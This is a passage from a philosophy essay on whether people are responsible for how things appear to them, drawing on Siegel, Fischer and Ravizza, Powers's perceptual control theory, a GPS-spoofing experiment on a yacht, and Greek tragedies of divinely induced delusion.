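The nurse who noticed that she did not have her glasses and carried on is easier to blame than Joyce, because she knew what was impairing her sight and the patient depended on her.

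*Perceptual Responsibilism* (2026), a paper in *Synthese*, extends duties of this kind. It holds that people have responsibilities to perceive in certain ways as moral and social agents as well as epistemic ones, but that all these responsibilities are epistemic, or at least have a unified epistemic character. Perceptual duties are more widespread on this view, but the further conditions are still needed because someone who breaches a duty may have an excuse.

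### Experiences that earlier beliefs distort

Joyce, as far as anyone knows, had no wish or expectation that Donald would be safe. Siegel's *The Rationality of Perception*, by contrast, concerns people whose outlook influences what they see. Her main example is a probably apocryphal early user of the microscope who believes, on poor grounds, that sperm cells contain tiny embryos. When he looks at some, he seems to see embryos in them because he favours the theory. Siegel asks whether this experience gives him as much reason to believe the theory as an indistinguishable experience would if his belief had not influenced it.

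If an experience shaped by a bad belief can support that belief, a person can make the belief well supported just by looking, which seems to be a kind of confirmation bias. If it can't, experience sometimes lacks the authority people normally grant it. Siegel accepts the second answer and calls such experiences "hijacked". She also argues that an experience can be the conclusion of an inference. Conclusions can be rational or irrational, so experiences can be too, and an irrational one counts against the person who has it.

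This would be a surprising kind of inference, since people do not notice making it and cannot choose not to. Siegel answers that much ordinary inference is also unnoticed and involuntary. A customer at a post office may form the impression that the clerk is kind without intending to work out what he is like or thinking about what supports the impression.

Lord, one of Siegel's critics, agrees that something is wrong with hijacked experiences but attributes it to a bad disposition to represent what is not there. Siegel replies that everyone is disposed to see the two equal lines in the familiar illusion as unequal, and that this seems to be no flaw beyond the inaccuracy itself. Her reply helps with the question of blame because it separates two equally involuntary kinds of misperception. Careful and careless people alike see the lines as unequal, but only someone who already holds an ill-founded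 belief sees the embryos.

Pautz objects with a case in which a hijacked hallucination turns into accurate perception. Nothing changes for the subject, so it seems odd that his reasons should suddenly improve. Siegel thinks we should give less weight to such examples, which lack a social setting, than to historically specific ones, especially the way people in the United States have perceived black people. In *Bias and Perception*, Siegel connects those cases to the question of how reasonable it is to act on what one "sees".

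Henke points out that Siegel's explanation makes three strong assumptions. Experiences must represent the world as being a certain way, including things like whether a man is angry. Beliefs and fears must be able to alter the experience itself, which some psychologists dispute. And the alteration must amount to an inference. If any of these assumptions is false, the man with the microscope may still reason badly, but the fault will be in what he concludes from his experience.

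Even if Siegel is right, she has shown only that an experience can be irrational, which is different from wrongdoing. People hold many irrational beliefs that nobody resents. Her account also doesn't require control over perception. She claims that what the man saw depended on something he had no good reason to believe, but not that he could have seen the cells differently by trying. If this dependence is enough for rational criticism, premise 1 of the numbered argument does not hold for every kind of criticism, though it may hold for blame.

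### Seeing as an expression of character

In *Responsibility For Perception*, Prettyman defends an active view of perception, on which people shape what they perceive. She argues that experience often reflects the perceiver's "moral personality", so people can be responsible for how things look to them, including when racist or sexist bias affects their vision. Downes, who summarises her work, lists ordinary cases in which people blame one another for not perceiving something: the dentist who should have seen the cavity, the referee who should have seen the penalty and the conductor who should have heard that the oboe was out of tune. People can train their perception to fit their professional and personal values, even though it may be passive at the moment it occurs.

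Responsibility for an experience can rest on indirect control over it or on its expressing the perceiver's personality, and one ground can be present without the other. Training gives the dentist indirect control, so a defender of premise 1 can accept her case. But an experience can express a man's personality even though he may never have had a good opportunity to become different. Rabinoff (2018), in *Perception in Aristotle's Ethics*, finds a similar idea in Aristotle, for whom particular things look distorted to someone of faulty character, much as wine tastes bitter to the sick. Aristotle still thought he had to explain how people come to be responsible for their characters.

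In a well-known example from Iris Murdoch, a woman finds her daughter-in-law vulgar and undignified. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, resolves to look again, and over time comes to see the girl as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. She behaves impeccably throughout, so whatever moral progress she makes is in her attention. In *The Racial Veil*, Hernandez builds on Murdoch's view to argue that there is a morally objectionable way of perceiving people of color, in which stereotypes and a failure to value people properly distort what the perceiver takes in.

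In *Racist perception*, Scott (2026) argues that whether a perception is racist depends on how it arose. A police officer whose racial hatred causes him to see a gun where a black man is holding a phone has a racist perception, because the experience manifests his racism. But having the experience does not make him any more racist than he was. Somebody else could have an experience with the same content because a third party had projected the image of a gun into the man's hand, and that observer's error would not be a sign of racism. Scott adds that a racist perception might even be accurate by luck.

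If Scott is right, the officer's biased seeing is evidence of a fault he already had. He should be criticized for his hatred, and the question is whether he can control that hatred rather than how things look to him. Some biased seeing may have no such attitude behind it. Scott mentions the possibility that a person's visual system becomes better tuned to the groups he has seen most, and leaves open whether that would count as racist. Prettyman's charge that a person's experience reflects his moral personality would poorly fit someone who grew up in one village and confuses the faces of strangers, at least until he learns of the problem and does nothing.

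Malmgren (2019), however, treats states of the early visual system as a paradigm of what people are *not* responsible for in the basic way they are responsible for their beliefs and intentions. At most, people have derivative responsibility for some such things, as someone does for a headache brought on by staying out late. This view is compatible with Henke's account and with the part of Prettyman's that rests on training. It conflicts with the suggestion that people deserve direct credit or discredit for how things look to them, unless that look arises after the early stages of vision.

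### Control as responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza kept the control condition but made it less demanding. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), they argued that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not have done anything else. Suppose a neuroscientist is ready to make a man commit a theft if the man shows any sign of changing his mind about it. The man never wavers, so the neuroscientist does nothing. The man stole for his own reasons, even though he could not have avoided stealing.

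According to Fischer and Ravizza, the agent has guidance control. The process that produced the act must be his own, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons. When he acts on such a process, he recognises reasons, some of them moral, in an intelligible pattern, and he would act differently in at least some situations where he had sufficient reason to. The process becomes his own when he comes to see himself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target of praise and blame for it. Guidance control does not require him to choose the inputs to the process.

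Fischer and Ravizza's test gives an unclear result for the nurse who hallucinates the name on the vial, because they had no general rule for saying where a process begins and ends. There was an excellent reason not to inject, since the vial held the wrong drug, but she did not respond to it because she was unaware of it. If the relevant process begins after the label has appeared to her, it may have been working perfectly. In that case she controlled her act, and her excuse must be ignorance. If the process includes her eyes and visual system, it was failing, and she may also have lacked control.

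Shoemaker (2022), in *Empathic Control?*, uses "voluntarists" for those who think responsibility requires control through choice or will over physical or mental acts. Voluntarists can object that responsiveness is a fact about what *would* happen in other situations. A man who sees a black stranger as a threat might relax if the stranger were in police uniform. This shows that his perception responds to something, but not that he had any choice about how this stranger looked to him tonight. The objection seems right about his perception. It has less force against holding him responsible for pulling out a weapon, because that was a voluntary act and Fischer and Ravizza originally offered their account as one of responsibility for conduct.

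A concern for fairness motivates voluntarism. Blame commonly involves sanction or harm, and it seems unfair to inflict that on people who had no opportunity to avoid it. Shoemaker mentions a case of Gary Watson's that weakens the link between being able to avoid blame and controlling what one is blamed for. A man takes a job keeping order at a dance hall, and one night the crowd is beyond anybody's control. His employer may fairly dismiss him, since he could have turned the job down. Joyce also took a job that exposed him to criticism for what he failed to see. However, it may be fair to dismiss someone who doesn't deserve resentment.

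### Answering for attitudes nobody chose

Pamela Hieronymi and Angela Smith depart further from voluntarism. People criticise others for being contemptuous or finding a cruel joke funny, even though no one chooses these reactions. Hieronymi holds that in believing that it is raining, a person settles for herself whether it is, and so can be asked for her reasons. She controls the belief in the sense that it embodies her answer and changes when her answer does. Smith holds that a person is answerable for whatever reflects, or is supposed to reflect, her judgment about what counts as a reason. For example, if a man forgets a close friend's birthday, this may show that the friend matters less to him than either of them thought.

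Smith applies the same idea to a lifeguard who carelessly falls asleep on duty while a swimmer struggles. The lifeguard did not choose to ignore the swimmer, but her failure to help can still reflect how seriously she took the reasons for staying awake.

This theory covers what a person notices and much of what Siegel and Prettyman discuss, but not bare sensations, because it applies only to states that ought to change in light of the person's judgment. Fear of a snake should fade once someone learns that the snake is rubber, and if it persists, the person is to that extent irrational. The lines in the illusion, however, still look unequal to a fully rational viewer. The stranger who "looks dangerous" seems to fall between these cases. The viewer can be asked to justify the appearance to the extent that it consists of fear, but not to the extent that it consists of a shape in the dark that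 resembles a gun.

According to Shoemaker, a voluntarist can either deny that people are responsible for attitudes at all or trace the attitudes they are responsible for to earlier choices. Tracing easily explains why a lifeguard who had been out drinking until four is responsible. It also agrees with Smith's theory that a lifeguard who loses consciousness from an illness she didn't know about is not responsible, since her collapse reflects neither an earlier choice nor a judgment of hers. Tracing and Smith's theory disagree about callousness that a person acquired in childhood and never had reason to question. A voluntarist may allow others to think badly of this person while denying that he deserves punishment or the kind of anger that is meant to hurt. This seems to me more plausible than treating every unchosen attitude as innocent.

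Smith's theory also has a problem with lapses that reflect no judgment. Randy, who drove past the shop where he had promised to buy bourbon, may have valued the promise as much as anyone could. Shoemaker raises a related problem about perceiving other people. A host whose loud music is keeping a neighbour awake after midnight may dislike her and be glad, or he may know she is awake and give it too little weight. In both cases he judges badly. But he may also be enjoying himself so much that her sleep never strikes him as a consideration. Shoemaker thinks people rightly hold one another responsible for this kind of blindness too, although neither choice nor judgment governs it. He argues that if responsibility always requires control, there must be a further kind of control, which he calls empathic control. A voluntarist will suspect that "control" here means little more than "something we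 blame people for".

Much everyday blame for biased seeing can be justified without these extensions. An essay on OUPblog argues that lack of control over an implicit bias may excuse people in the moment, but that they have a duty to change how they see once they recognise the bias. Madva, in *Implicit Bias, Moods, and Moral Responsibility*, adds that people are often partly aware of their biases, as they are of their moods, and so are partly responsible for those biases. The man whom the AskPhilosophers reader imagined may therefore bear little responsibility at first but much more after many repetitions.

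### False inputs and altered values

In one version of the nurse's case, someone else uses a device to alter what she sees. In another, the device leaves her eyesight alone but makes her want to poison the patient. One might think that false perceptions excuse her act without undermining her moral agency, whereas changes to her values or reasoning threaten that agency.

Scott's example of the projected gun supports the first half of this claim. People who fall for the projection are no worse for it, and they can still weigh reasons as well as before. Scott also imagines a demon that reads a racist's hatred and projects illusions to match. The man's racism helps to cause his false perception, but the perception does not manifest his racism, because the demon's intervention breaks the right sort of connection between the two.

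However, the agent is excused because the information is false, not because someone else controls the input. A poisoner who reads an accurate label would be just as much to blame if a device had shown it to him.

Alfred Mele's examples concern values. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a dean admires the industry of a philosopher called Ann and has brainwashers secretly give her easygoing colleague Beth the same values. The two now think alike, but Mele concludes that Beth does not work autonomously in the way Ann does, because an agent's history matters and Beth woke up with the devotion to work that Ann had developed over years. In a later case, manipulators give a very kind woman the values of a killer overnight, and Mele thinks she is not responsible for killing someone the next day.

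Khoury (2011), in *Moral Responsibility and Quality of Will*, argues instead that responsibility depends entirely on the agent's mental states at the time of the action. On this view, if the kind woman's state of mind really is the same as an ordinary killer's, she is equally responsible, and the manipulators have made her a bad agent without removing her agency. The principle also implies that the nurse deserves the same verdict for the injection whether a printer, a hallucination or a device misled her, as long as her mind was the same in each case.

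Derk Pereboom uses four cases to argue against responsibility in a deterministic world. In the first, neuroscientists steer a man's reasoning. In all four, the man, Plum, kills a woman, White, for his own advantage, and he meets the conditions for responsibility that philosophers such as Fischer and Ravizza usually set, including some responsiveness to moral reasons.

1. Neuroscientists act directly on Plum's brain as he reasons, making his reasoning strongly self-interested.
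2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life so that he often reasons in this way.
3. His household and community trained him to reason in this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything he does.

Pereboom holds that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is enough to make him responsible. Some opponents look for such a difference, for instance by denying that the reasoning in the first case is Plum's own. Michael McKenna instead starts from the ordinary man in the fourth case and works backwards, arguing that if a normal person is responsible under determinism, the manipulated Plum may be too.

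These replies leave the second half of the tempting claim in dispute. They also show that whether someone is responsible for an act is a separate question from whether he is a moral agent, even when his values change. Pereboom's Plum can still recognise moral reasons, so he may be a poor candidate for exemption whether or not he deserves blame for this killing. A device that destroyed his capacity to understand reasons would exempt him much more clearly than one that made him selfish.

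### When someone controls every input

Pereboom's third case also undermines the division between inputs and values, because a household trains a child mostly through what the child sees and hears. Someone who controlled those inputs for long enough could shape the child's values without intervening directly in the brain or telling a lie. Years of accurate reports about one group's crimes, and silence about everyone else's, might be enough.

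Whether the truth would undo a manipulation's effects is a better test than the route the manipulation took. The nurse would put the vial down if someone told her about the device. A man who hates his neighbour because of a forged letter may stop hating him when he learns of the forgery. But hatred formed over twenty years of selected reports may survive a full account of how it arose. If it does, controlling a person's inputs has had the same result as the brainwashing Mele describes.

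Suppose that an operator supplies everything a woman sees, hears and feels from birth. Berkeley thought that God does this for everyone, and he still held that people sin. If the supplied world is orderly and includes other people, or convincing imitations of them, she can learn what a promise is, make one and break it for money. She may be wrong about what she is doing, and perhaps she harms nobody. Her greed is still her own on Khoury's principle, and the process behind her choice can meet Fischer and Ravizza's test. Lifelong control of everything she perceives therefore does not by itself prevent her from being a moral agent.

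The operator could use his power to get her to do particular things. If she takes a bribe because he shows her a real opportunity to take one, they are both to blame. If he can make her injure someone only by persuading her that she is defending a child, she has an excuse, and his need to deceive her is evidence of her good values. He might also hide every sign of other people's pain throughout her life. She would resemble Shoemaker's oblivious host, except that she never had a chance to notice. Whether she is excused each time or exempt altogether depends on whether she would come to care once the signs appeared, and after a lifetime without them she might not.

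Her agency is most at risk if what she perceives does not depend on what she does. She might reach out and the scene would stay the same, or it might change when she had not moved. She could not learn that one movement brings a cup closer and another knocks it over, so she could hardly form an intention to do either. In the orderly world, the operator also chose all her inputs, but he let them change in regular ways when she acted.

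## Purposive action as the control of what one perceives

Perceptual control theory starts from the fact that what people perceive depends partly on what they do. William Powers worked out the basic ideas with two colleagues in the 1950s, and Powers (1973) presented them in full in *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. According to the theory, an agent acts to bring something it perceives to a reference value and keep it there. For example, a woman in a shower turns the hot tap until the water feels right, and turns it again when somebody else runs a bath.

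### Two meanings of "control of perception"

Powers's view is compatible with premise 3 of the numbered argument, that agents do not control how things appear to them, even though his book's title seems to contradict it. He was not claiming that people choose how things appear. The woman in the shower changes how the water feels by changing the water, but she cannot make scalding water feel lukewarm by wanting it to. A nurse looking for a certain drug can put back one vial after another until she sees the right name on a label. She controls which name she sees, in Powers's sense, although she has no choice about how any particular label looks to her.

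Premise 3 is therefore too broad, because people constantly affect how things appear to them by acting on those things. A defender of the argument has to restrict it to how things appear *given* the state of the world and of the perceiver's senses. The restricted premise is plausible, and Powers had no need to deny it. It also covers the nurse whose vial has a misprinted label, since being free to pick up a different vial does not help her if she has no reason to.

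### The loop in numbers

In the simplest version of the theory, a perceived quantity *p* is the sum of the effect of the agent's own action, *o*, and the effect of everything else, which engineers call the disturbance, *d*:

*p* = *o* + *d*

The action depends in turn on the gap between the reference value *r* and the perception:

*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*)

Here *G* is the gain, the amount of action for each unit of error. Putting the second equation into the first gives *p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*, and solving for *p* gives:

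*p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

Suppose that *r* is 0, *G* is 99 and *d* is 10. Then *p* is 10/100, or 0.1, and *o* is 99 × (0 − 0.1), or −9.9. The action cancels almost all of the disturbance, so the perception barely moves. If the agent then changes the reference value to 5 and the disturbance stays the same, the perception settles at 5.05 and the action at −4.95.

The error of 0.1 and the action of −9.9 describe the loop after it has settled. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, worked out how it can reach that state. When the disturbance first arrives, the perception is 10 and the second equation gives an action of −990. An agent that made this whole correction at once would overshoot enormously, and each later correction would be larger still. The loop settles if, at each step, the action moves only a small fraction of the way toward the value the equation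 gives. With a gain of 99, the best fraction is one hundredth, which takes the action straight from 0 to −9.9. With a fraction of two hundredths or more, the loop never settles.

In any system that obeys these equations, action depends on the reference value as well as the appearance. The strong reading of premise 2, on which the appearance alone settles what the agent does, is therefore false of such systems. Two people with different reference values may feel the same water and turn the tap in opposite directions. The appearance is also partly a result of the agent's earlier actions. However, someone who doubts that people are responsible for anything can ask whether people control their reference values either.

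### A tracking experiment

Powers tested the theory with people who had practised a simple task. Each subject used a control stick to keep a short bar of light level with a row of dots on a screen for 60 seconds. A computer set the bar's position by adding a slowly changing random number to the position of the stick. The subject could see the bar but not the number.

The bar typically strayed from its mark by about 2 per cent of the full scale. The stick's movements mirrored the hidden disturbance, with a correlation normally above .99 in size. The bar's position normally had a correlation below .1 with both the stick's movements and the disturbance. Powers estimated a gain of at least 30 for most practised subjects, which would leave about 3 per cent of a disturbance uncorrected.

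The disturbance explains why the hand moved as it did from moment to moment, but not why the bar stayed at a particular height. When Powers asked subjects to hold the bar at some other height, they chose one and held the bar there just as well. Anyone who looked only at the disturbance and the hand would miss this choice and might conclude that the disturbance was driving the hand.

Skill with a control stick is narrow evidence for a theory of all purposive action. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* mentions similar models of how people run to catch a fly ball and choose nurses' work schedules. Supporters claim the theory covers much more, and *To Mix or Not To Mix?* extends it to satisfaction in a relationship and progress in a career, which are far harder to measure than the height of a bar of light.

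### Finding out what someone intends

If an intention is a reference value for something the agent perceives, an observer can look for it by experiment. The procedure, known as the test for the controlled variable, has five steps:

1. Guess which quantity the agent is controlling.
2. Disturb that quantity, and work out how far it would move if the agent did nothing.
3. Measure how far it actually moves. If the agent's actions cancel most of the disturbance, the guess may be right.
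4. If they do not, revise the guess and try again.
5. Once a guess succeeds, prevent the agent from perceiving the quantity and check that the control stops.

In an article reprinted in *Living Control Systems*, Powers (1989) imagines a soldier standing at attention. A sideways force of one kilogram should raise his arm about 30 degrees if he does nothing, but the arm moves only one degree, so he is probably controlling its position. Someone then orders him to point at a passing helicopter. His arm still resists brief pushes, but over several seconds it drifts upwards and sideways. An observer now guesses that he is controlling the angle between his arm and his line of sight to the helicopter. To test this, the observer radios the pilot to change course, and the soldier keeps pointing at the helicopter.

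Powers concludes that the soldier has goals at two levels, since he keeps pointing at the helicopter by continually changing the reference value for his arm's position. He may be pointing because of a still higher goal, that of obeying orders. An observer moves up this hierarchy by asking *why* the soldier is doing something and down it by asking *how*.

Powers demonstrated the last step of the test with four bars on the screen. One stick moved all four, and the subject chose one of them to hold still. When Powers covered that bar with cardboard, the subject could no longer control it, but covering the others made no difference.

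Watching people without disturbing anything is a much less reliable way to find out what they are controlling. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video in which a demonstrator and a volunteer each moved a pen inside one end of a knotted rubber band. The volunteer's only instruction was to keep the knot over a dot. None of the 102 viewers in the first study guessed this, and in the second study only 26 of the 203 people new to the video did. Many thought the volunteer was copying the demonstrator or drawing a picture, such as two kangaroos boxing. A computer model programmed only to keep the knot over the dot reproduced the volunteer's pen movements with a correlation of .98.

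To keep the knot still, the volunteer had to move the pen in the opposite direction to the demonstrator's. The demonstrator could presumably have got the volunteer to write an insult the right way up by writing it upside down. Someone who discovered what the volunteer was controlling would then have good reason to blame the demonstrator rather than the volunteer. But people are responsible for some side effects they do not intend. If the volunteer saw the insult taking shape and carried on, "I was only watching the knot" would be a weaker excuse.

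The test is also hard to apply to a single past act, because it requires repeated disturbances and the nurse's injection can't be repeated. Whether she was trying to give the right drug depends on what she would have done if the label had shown a different name. Her habits and earlier conduct may be good evidence about that.

### When someone falsifies the signal

Willett and colleagues found that their model fitted best when its target for the knot lay slightly to one side of the dot. They concluded that the volunteer was looking at the board from an angle, so the knot appeared to cover the dot when it was actually off-centre. The volunteer was controlling the *perceived* position of the knot.

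A false signal can have the same effect on purpose. Call the real quantity *w*, and suppose that someone secretly adds a constant *b* to what the agent perceives:

*w* = *o* + *d*

*p* = *w* + *b*

If *b* is 5 and the reference value, gain and disturbance are unchanged, the perception settles at 0.15 and the action at −14.85. The agent perceives almost no error, but the real quantity is −4.85. Without the false signal, it would have been 0.1. Powers recognised this weakness when he wrote that a control system protects the external quantity only if its sensor's properties stay constant.

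Better control makes the deception more effective. If the gain were 1 instead of 99, the same false signal would shift the real quantity by only 2.5, because the agent would correct less of the apparent error. A careful person who trusts a false instrument may therefore be easier to steer than a careless one.

In 2013, a research team led by Todd Humphreys steered a 213-foot yacht in this way after being invited aboard. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013), the researchers broadcast counterfeit GPS signals from the upper deck and gradually overpowered the real ones. When the navigation system indicated that the yacht was off course, the crew corrected it. Each correction moved the yacht slightly away from its true course, although the electronic chart showed a straight line. After several corrections, the yacht was on a parallel track hundreds of metres from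 the intended one.

The crew evidently intended to follow the line on the chart, since they corrected each departure that the system reported. The researchers controlled where the yacht actually went. If it had struck a rock, the crew would have had a strong excuse, though only a partial one if a careful crew would have noticed something wrong, and the researchers would have been the obvious people to blame. Humphreys said that everyone could feel the ship turn while the chart showed a straight line.

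However, not every false signal is set by someone. Nobody arranged the volunteer's angle of view, and a label may be misprinted through a fault no one could have foreseen. A person who sets a false signal is responsible for its effects only if they knew or should have known what would follow.

### The thermostat objection

Controlling a perceived quantity is not enough for moral agency, because a thermostat controls one and is not a moral agent. A thermostat passes the test for the controlled variable. If someone opens a window on a cold day, the heating comes on and cancels much of the fall in temperature. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the sensor, the thermostat shuts off the heating and the room gets cold, much as the yacht left its course, but resenting the thermostat for this would make no sense.

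In his 1986 essay "On Purpose", Powers argued that every control system has a purpose, whether or not it is conscious or complex, and he counted the enzymes that repair DNA as an example. But he was explaining purpose, and a theory of purpose need not be a theory of responsibility. The objection defeats only the claim that control of perception is *sufficient* for moral agency.

Controlling what one perceives may not be necessary for every responsible act. A guard who fires at a sudden noise cannot correct the shot once he has fired. Powers himself warned against assuming that any given example of behaviour involves a control system. A defender of the theory could say that the guard was controlling something over a longer period, such as how safe he felt, but would need evidence of this from before the shot.

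### Who sets the reference values

Powers saw an important difference between a thermostat and a living thing. A householder sets the thermostat's reference value, whereas an organism's reference values come from processes inside it. *Ensoul (2023)* makes the same distinction and adds that a thermostat typically cannot change the temperature it maintains. The distinction is less sharp for more elaborate machines because, as *When causation does not imply correlation (2015)* points out, one control system can supply the reference value for another. A heating system might lower its own target temperature whenever the price of gas rose, but that would not make it a candidate for blame.

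People have many more levels of goals than a heating system, but Powers thought their hierarchy also has a top. He wrote that organisms determine for themselves what they sense at every level "except the highest". At that level, heredity sets the reference values for quantities that matter to survival, and perhaps for much else. When these quantities depart from their reference values, the error drives a process Powers called reorganization, which changes the learned control systems at lower levels.

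This brings back Galen Strawson's regress, because each goal depends on a higher one, and the chain ends in a goal the agent did not set. She may still be able to revise most of the goals she acts on, including the ones others blame her for.

The psychologist Albert Bandura emphasised abilities that a simple feedback loop lacks. *Social Cognitive Theory* describes people as thinking ahead, reflecting on themselves and adopting standards for their own behaviour. Bandura wrote that if outside consequences alone regulated what people did, they would turn like weathervanes with every passing influence. He and Edwin Locke criticised control theory in 2003, and he returned to the subject in 2012. Vancouver defended control theory both times and recounts the dispute in *Response to Bandura*.

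A runner who reaches her target time may set herself a harder one, which creates an error where there was none. A single loop with a fixed reference value could not do this. Powers could explain it by adding a higher loop that controls, say, how quickly she is improving. It is less clear that adding loops could explain how she thinks a standard is *worth* adopting, rather than merely having it.

Moral agency requires that some of these standards respond to moral reasons. An observer could look for this by giving the agent a reason instead of a push. If a colleague tells the nurse that the drug she is looking for would harm this patient, she will probably stop looking. Telling a thermostat that the heat is harming someone has no effect. An engineer could add a sensor that shuts off the boiler when carbon monoxide builds up, but the system would still heat the room of a patient with a dangerous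 fever. The nurse can recognise harms she has never met before and take account of a promise or a patient's refusal. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an intelligible pattern of responses to reasons, some of them moral, captures this difference better than the loop equations, which both a thermostat and a nurse could satisfy.

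## Historical and literary cases of people deceived by gods and demons

Greek poets told stories in which a god steers a person by changing what he sees, much as the researchers on the yacht steered its crew. In most of these stories, people argue afterwards about who should be held responsible for the harm, and the poet had to give them arguments an audience would take seriously. The stories are invented, so they are not evidence about how perception works.

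### Ajax, Heracles and Agave

Sophocles' *Ajax*, a tragedy of the fifth century BC, opens on the morning after Ajax has tried to kill the Greek commanders at Troy. The army had awarded the dead Achilles' armour to Odysseus, and Ajax thought it should have been his. He reached the commanders' gates at night, but the goddess Athena put false images before his eyes. Believing that he was killing his enemies, he slaughtered the army's cattle and sheep, along with the herdsmen, and took some of the animals back to his hut to torture.

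When Ajax recovers, he is ashamed of having butchered farm animals and sorry that the commanders are still alive, and he never regrets planning to kill them. After he kills himself, Menelaus, one of the men he set out to murder, forbids anyone to bury him. Ajax's half-brother Teucer asks how a living man can complain that Ajax killed him, and Menelaus answers that only a god saved him. Odysseus wins Ajax a burial by arguing that he was the best of the Greeks after Achilles. Neither Teucer nor Odysseus argues that Ajax's delusion excuses him.

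In Euripides' *Heracles*, the goddess Hera sends Madness against Heracles just after he has finished his labours. He imagines that he has travelled to the city of Eurystheus, the king who set him those labours, and hunts down his own three sons, believing they are the king's. One boy throws himself at his father's knees and tells him that he is Heracles' own son. Heracles kills him anyway, then kills his wife and the last boy.

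In a third play, Euripides' *Bacchae*, the god Dionysus drives the women of Thebes mad because his mother's sisters have denied that he is a son of Zeus. One of the sisters, Agave, leads the women who tear her son Pentheus to pieces, though he too tells his killer who he is. Agave carries his head home, thinking it is a lion's, and invites others to share the feast. Her father Cadmus brings her back to her senses by asking whether the sky looks the same as before, whom she married, what son she bore and whose head she is holding. He then tells her to look at it properly.

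If we judge each of the three by what they thought they were doing, Ajax comes out worse than if we considered only his actual victims, because he thought he was murdering his commanders. Agave thought she was hunting a lion, which is no crime. Heracles falls between them. He thought he was killing an enemy's children, but it would still have been wrong to kill a boy who was at his knees begging for his life. A false appearance can excuse a person only for the difference between what he did and what he thought he was doing.

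The origin of the intention also matters. Ajax made his plan before Athena interfered with his sight. Heracles has a better claim that the whole project was foreign to him, because his wish to attack Eurystheus at that moment came with the madness.

Heracles and Agave also differ from the nurse who hallucinates the name on a vial but would put it down if she noticed the wrong colour. They hear the truth from their victims and carry on. They do not respond to reasons while the madness lasts, so they seem exempt from blame for that time rather than excused for one act. Agave's agency returns as Cadmus questions her, when what he tells her begins to affect what she sees. Sceptics later cited Heracles against the Stoic theory of assent because he accepted a false appearance as firmly as a true one.

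### Who answers for the killings

In Euripides, Heracles asks who killed his children, and his father Amphitryon replies, "You and your bow and some god, whoever is to blame." Amphitryon names Heracles as the cause but leaves the blame open. Heracles' friend Theseus immediately says that this is Hera's work. He uncovers Heracles' face, dismisses the danger of pollution (the stain the Greeks believed a killing left on the killer), and talks him out of suicide.

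Yet Hera's messenger says that Hera wants to brand Heracles with the guilt of killing his family. That plan would fail if everyone thought a deceived killer was a bystander to his own act. Even Madness tries to avoid the blame, calling on the sun to witness that she is acting against her will.

Agave goes into exile with her sisters. Dionysus justifies the family's suffering by their refusal to honour him, and Cadmus admits the offence but tells the god that the punishment goes too far. Agave's denial of the god's parentage was a free act that led to the madness in which she killed, but it is a weak basis for tracing responsibility for the killing back to her, because nothing about it would have warned her that she might kill her son. Dionysus is punishing the earlier offence, and the killing is part of the punishment.

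### Agamemnon's clouded mind

Agamemnon, the commander-in-chief in Homer's *Iliad*, perceives the situation correctly when he deliberately takes the captive woman Briseis from Achilles. In book 19, with the war going badly, he says that he was not the cause, and that Zeus, his fate and an Erinys (a spirit who enforces fate) put *atē*, or clouded judgment, into his mind. He then offers Achilles abundant compensation.

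In *The Greeks and the Irrational*, Dodds (1951) argued that Agamemnon was not evading responsibility when he attributed his conduct to the gods. Achilles, whom Agamemnon had wronged, explains that conduct in the same way, and had done so before any reconciliation was in view. *Atē* is a temporary clouding of the mind, an example of what Dodds called "psychic intervention". Such explanations also appear in Homer for follies that need no moral excuse, as when Zeus takes away the wits of the warrior Glaucus, who swaps gold armour for bronze. Dodds thought that Homeric people described character as a matter of what a person knows, so an impulse at odds with that knowledge seemed to come from outside. Attributing the impulse to a god also relieved them of unbearable shame. According to Dodds, Agamemnon had to compensate Achilles in any case, because early Greek justice considered only the act.

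In *E.R. Dodds and the Irrational*, Margalit Finkelberg (2012) objects that Dodds left no room for wrongs that people commit with a clear head. She points to Aegisthus in the *Odyssey*. Hermes warned him not to kill Agamemnon or marry Agamemnon's wife, and told him that revenge would follow. He did both, and Zeus complains that mortals blame the gods for troubles they bring on themselves. Homer calls such conduct *atasthaliē*, or recklessness, rather than *atē*, and typically applies the word to people who ignored a warning. On this reading, responsibility in the epics depends largely on what the agent knew. Agamemnon is not morally responsible for an act that came from *atē*, but he is socially responsible because he shares his community's knowledge of what counts as an insult.

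The contrast is less clear than Finkelberg makes it, because Agamemnon was warned too. In book 1 Nestor tells him not to take Briseis from Achilles, and in book 9 Nestor reminds him of that advice. Homer's characters may have called an act *atē* partly because they wanted a settlement with the man who had done it, and nobody wanted a settlement with Aegisthus.

### Cause, intention, state and response

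Agamemnon denies that he was *aitios*, a word that covers both being the cause of something and being to blame for it. Bernard Williams (1993), in *Shame and Necessity*, compared him with Telemachus in the *Odyssey*, who leaves a storeroom door open, so that his father's enemies get hold of weapons. Telemachus says that he alone was *aitios*, although he did not mean to leave the door open. Agamemnon meant to do what he did and says he was not *aitios*. To make sense of the pair, Williams separated four elements that he thought every conception of responsibility contains:

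- *Cause.* Someone brought about a bad state of affairs by what he did.
- *Intention.* He did or did not intend that state of affairs.
- *State.* He was or was not in a normal state of mind at the time.
- *Response.* It is his business, if anyone's, to make up for it.

Telemachus caused harm unintentionally in a normal state of mind, whereas Agamemnon caused it intentionally in an abnormal one. Either may have to make amends, and Agamemnon insists on doing so, so when he says that he was not *aitios*, he is talking about his state of mind. Ajax was also in an abnormal state, but Williams distinguished his case from Agamemnon's because madness changed Agamemnon's purposes, while it changed Ajax's perceptions and not his purposes.

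The distinction answers part of Dodds's claim that early Greek justice ignored intention. Homer's characters noticed whether people meant what they did, and Homer himself says that the warrior Diomedes deliberately missed a man with his spear. The characters also thought that harm calls for amends even when nobody meant it, much as people who sue over accidents do today.

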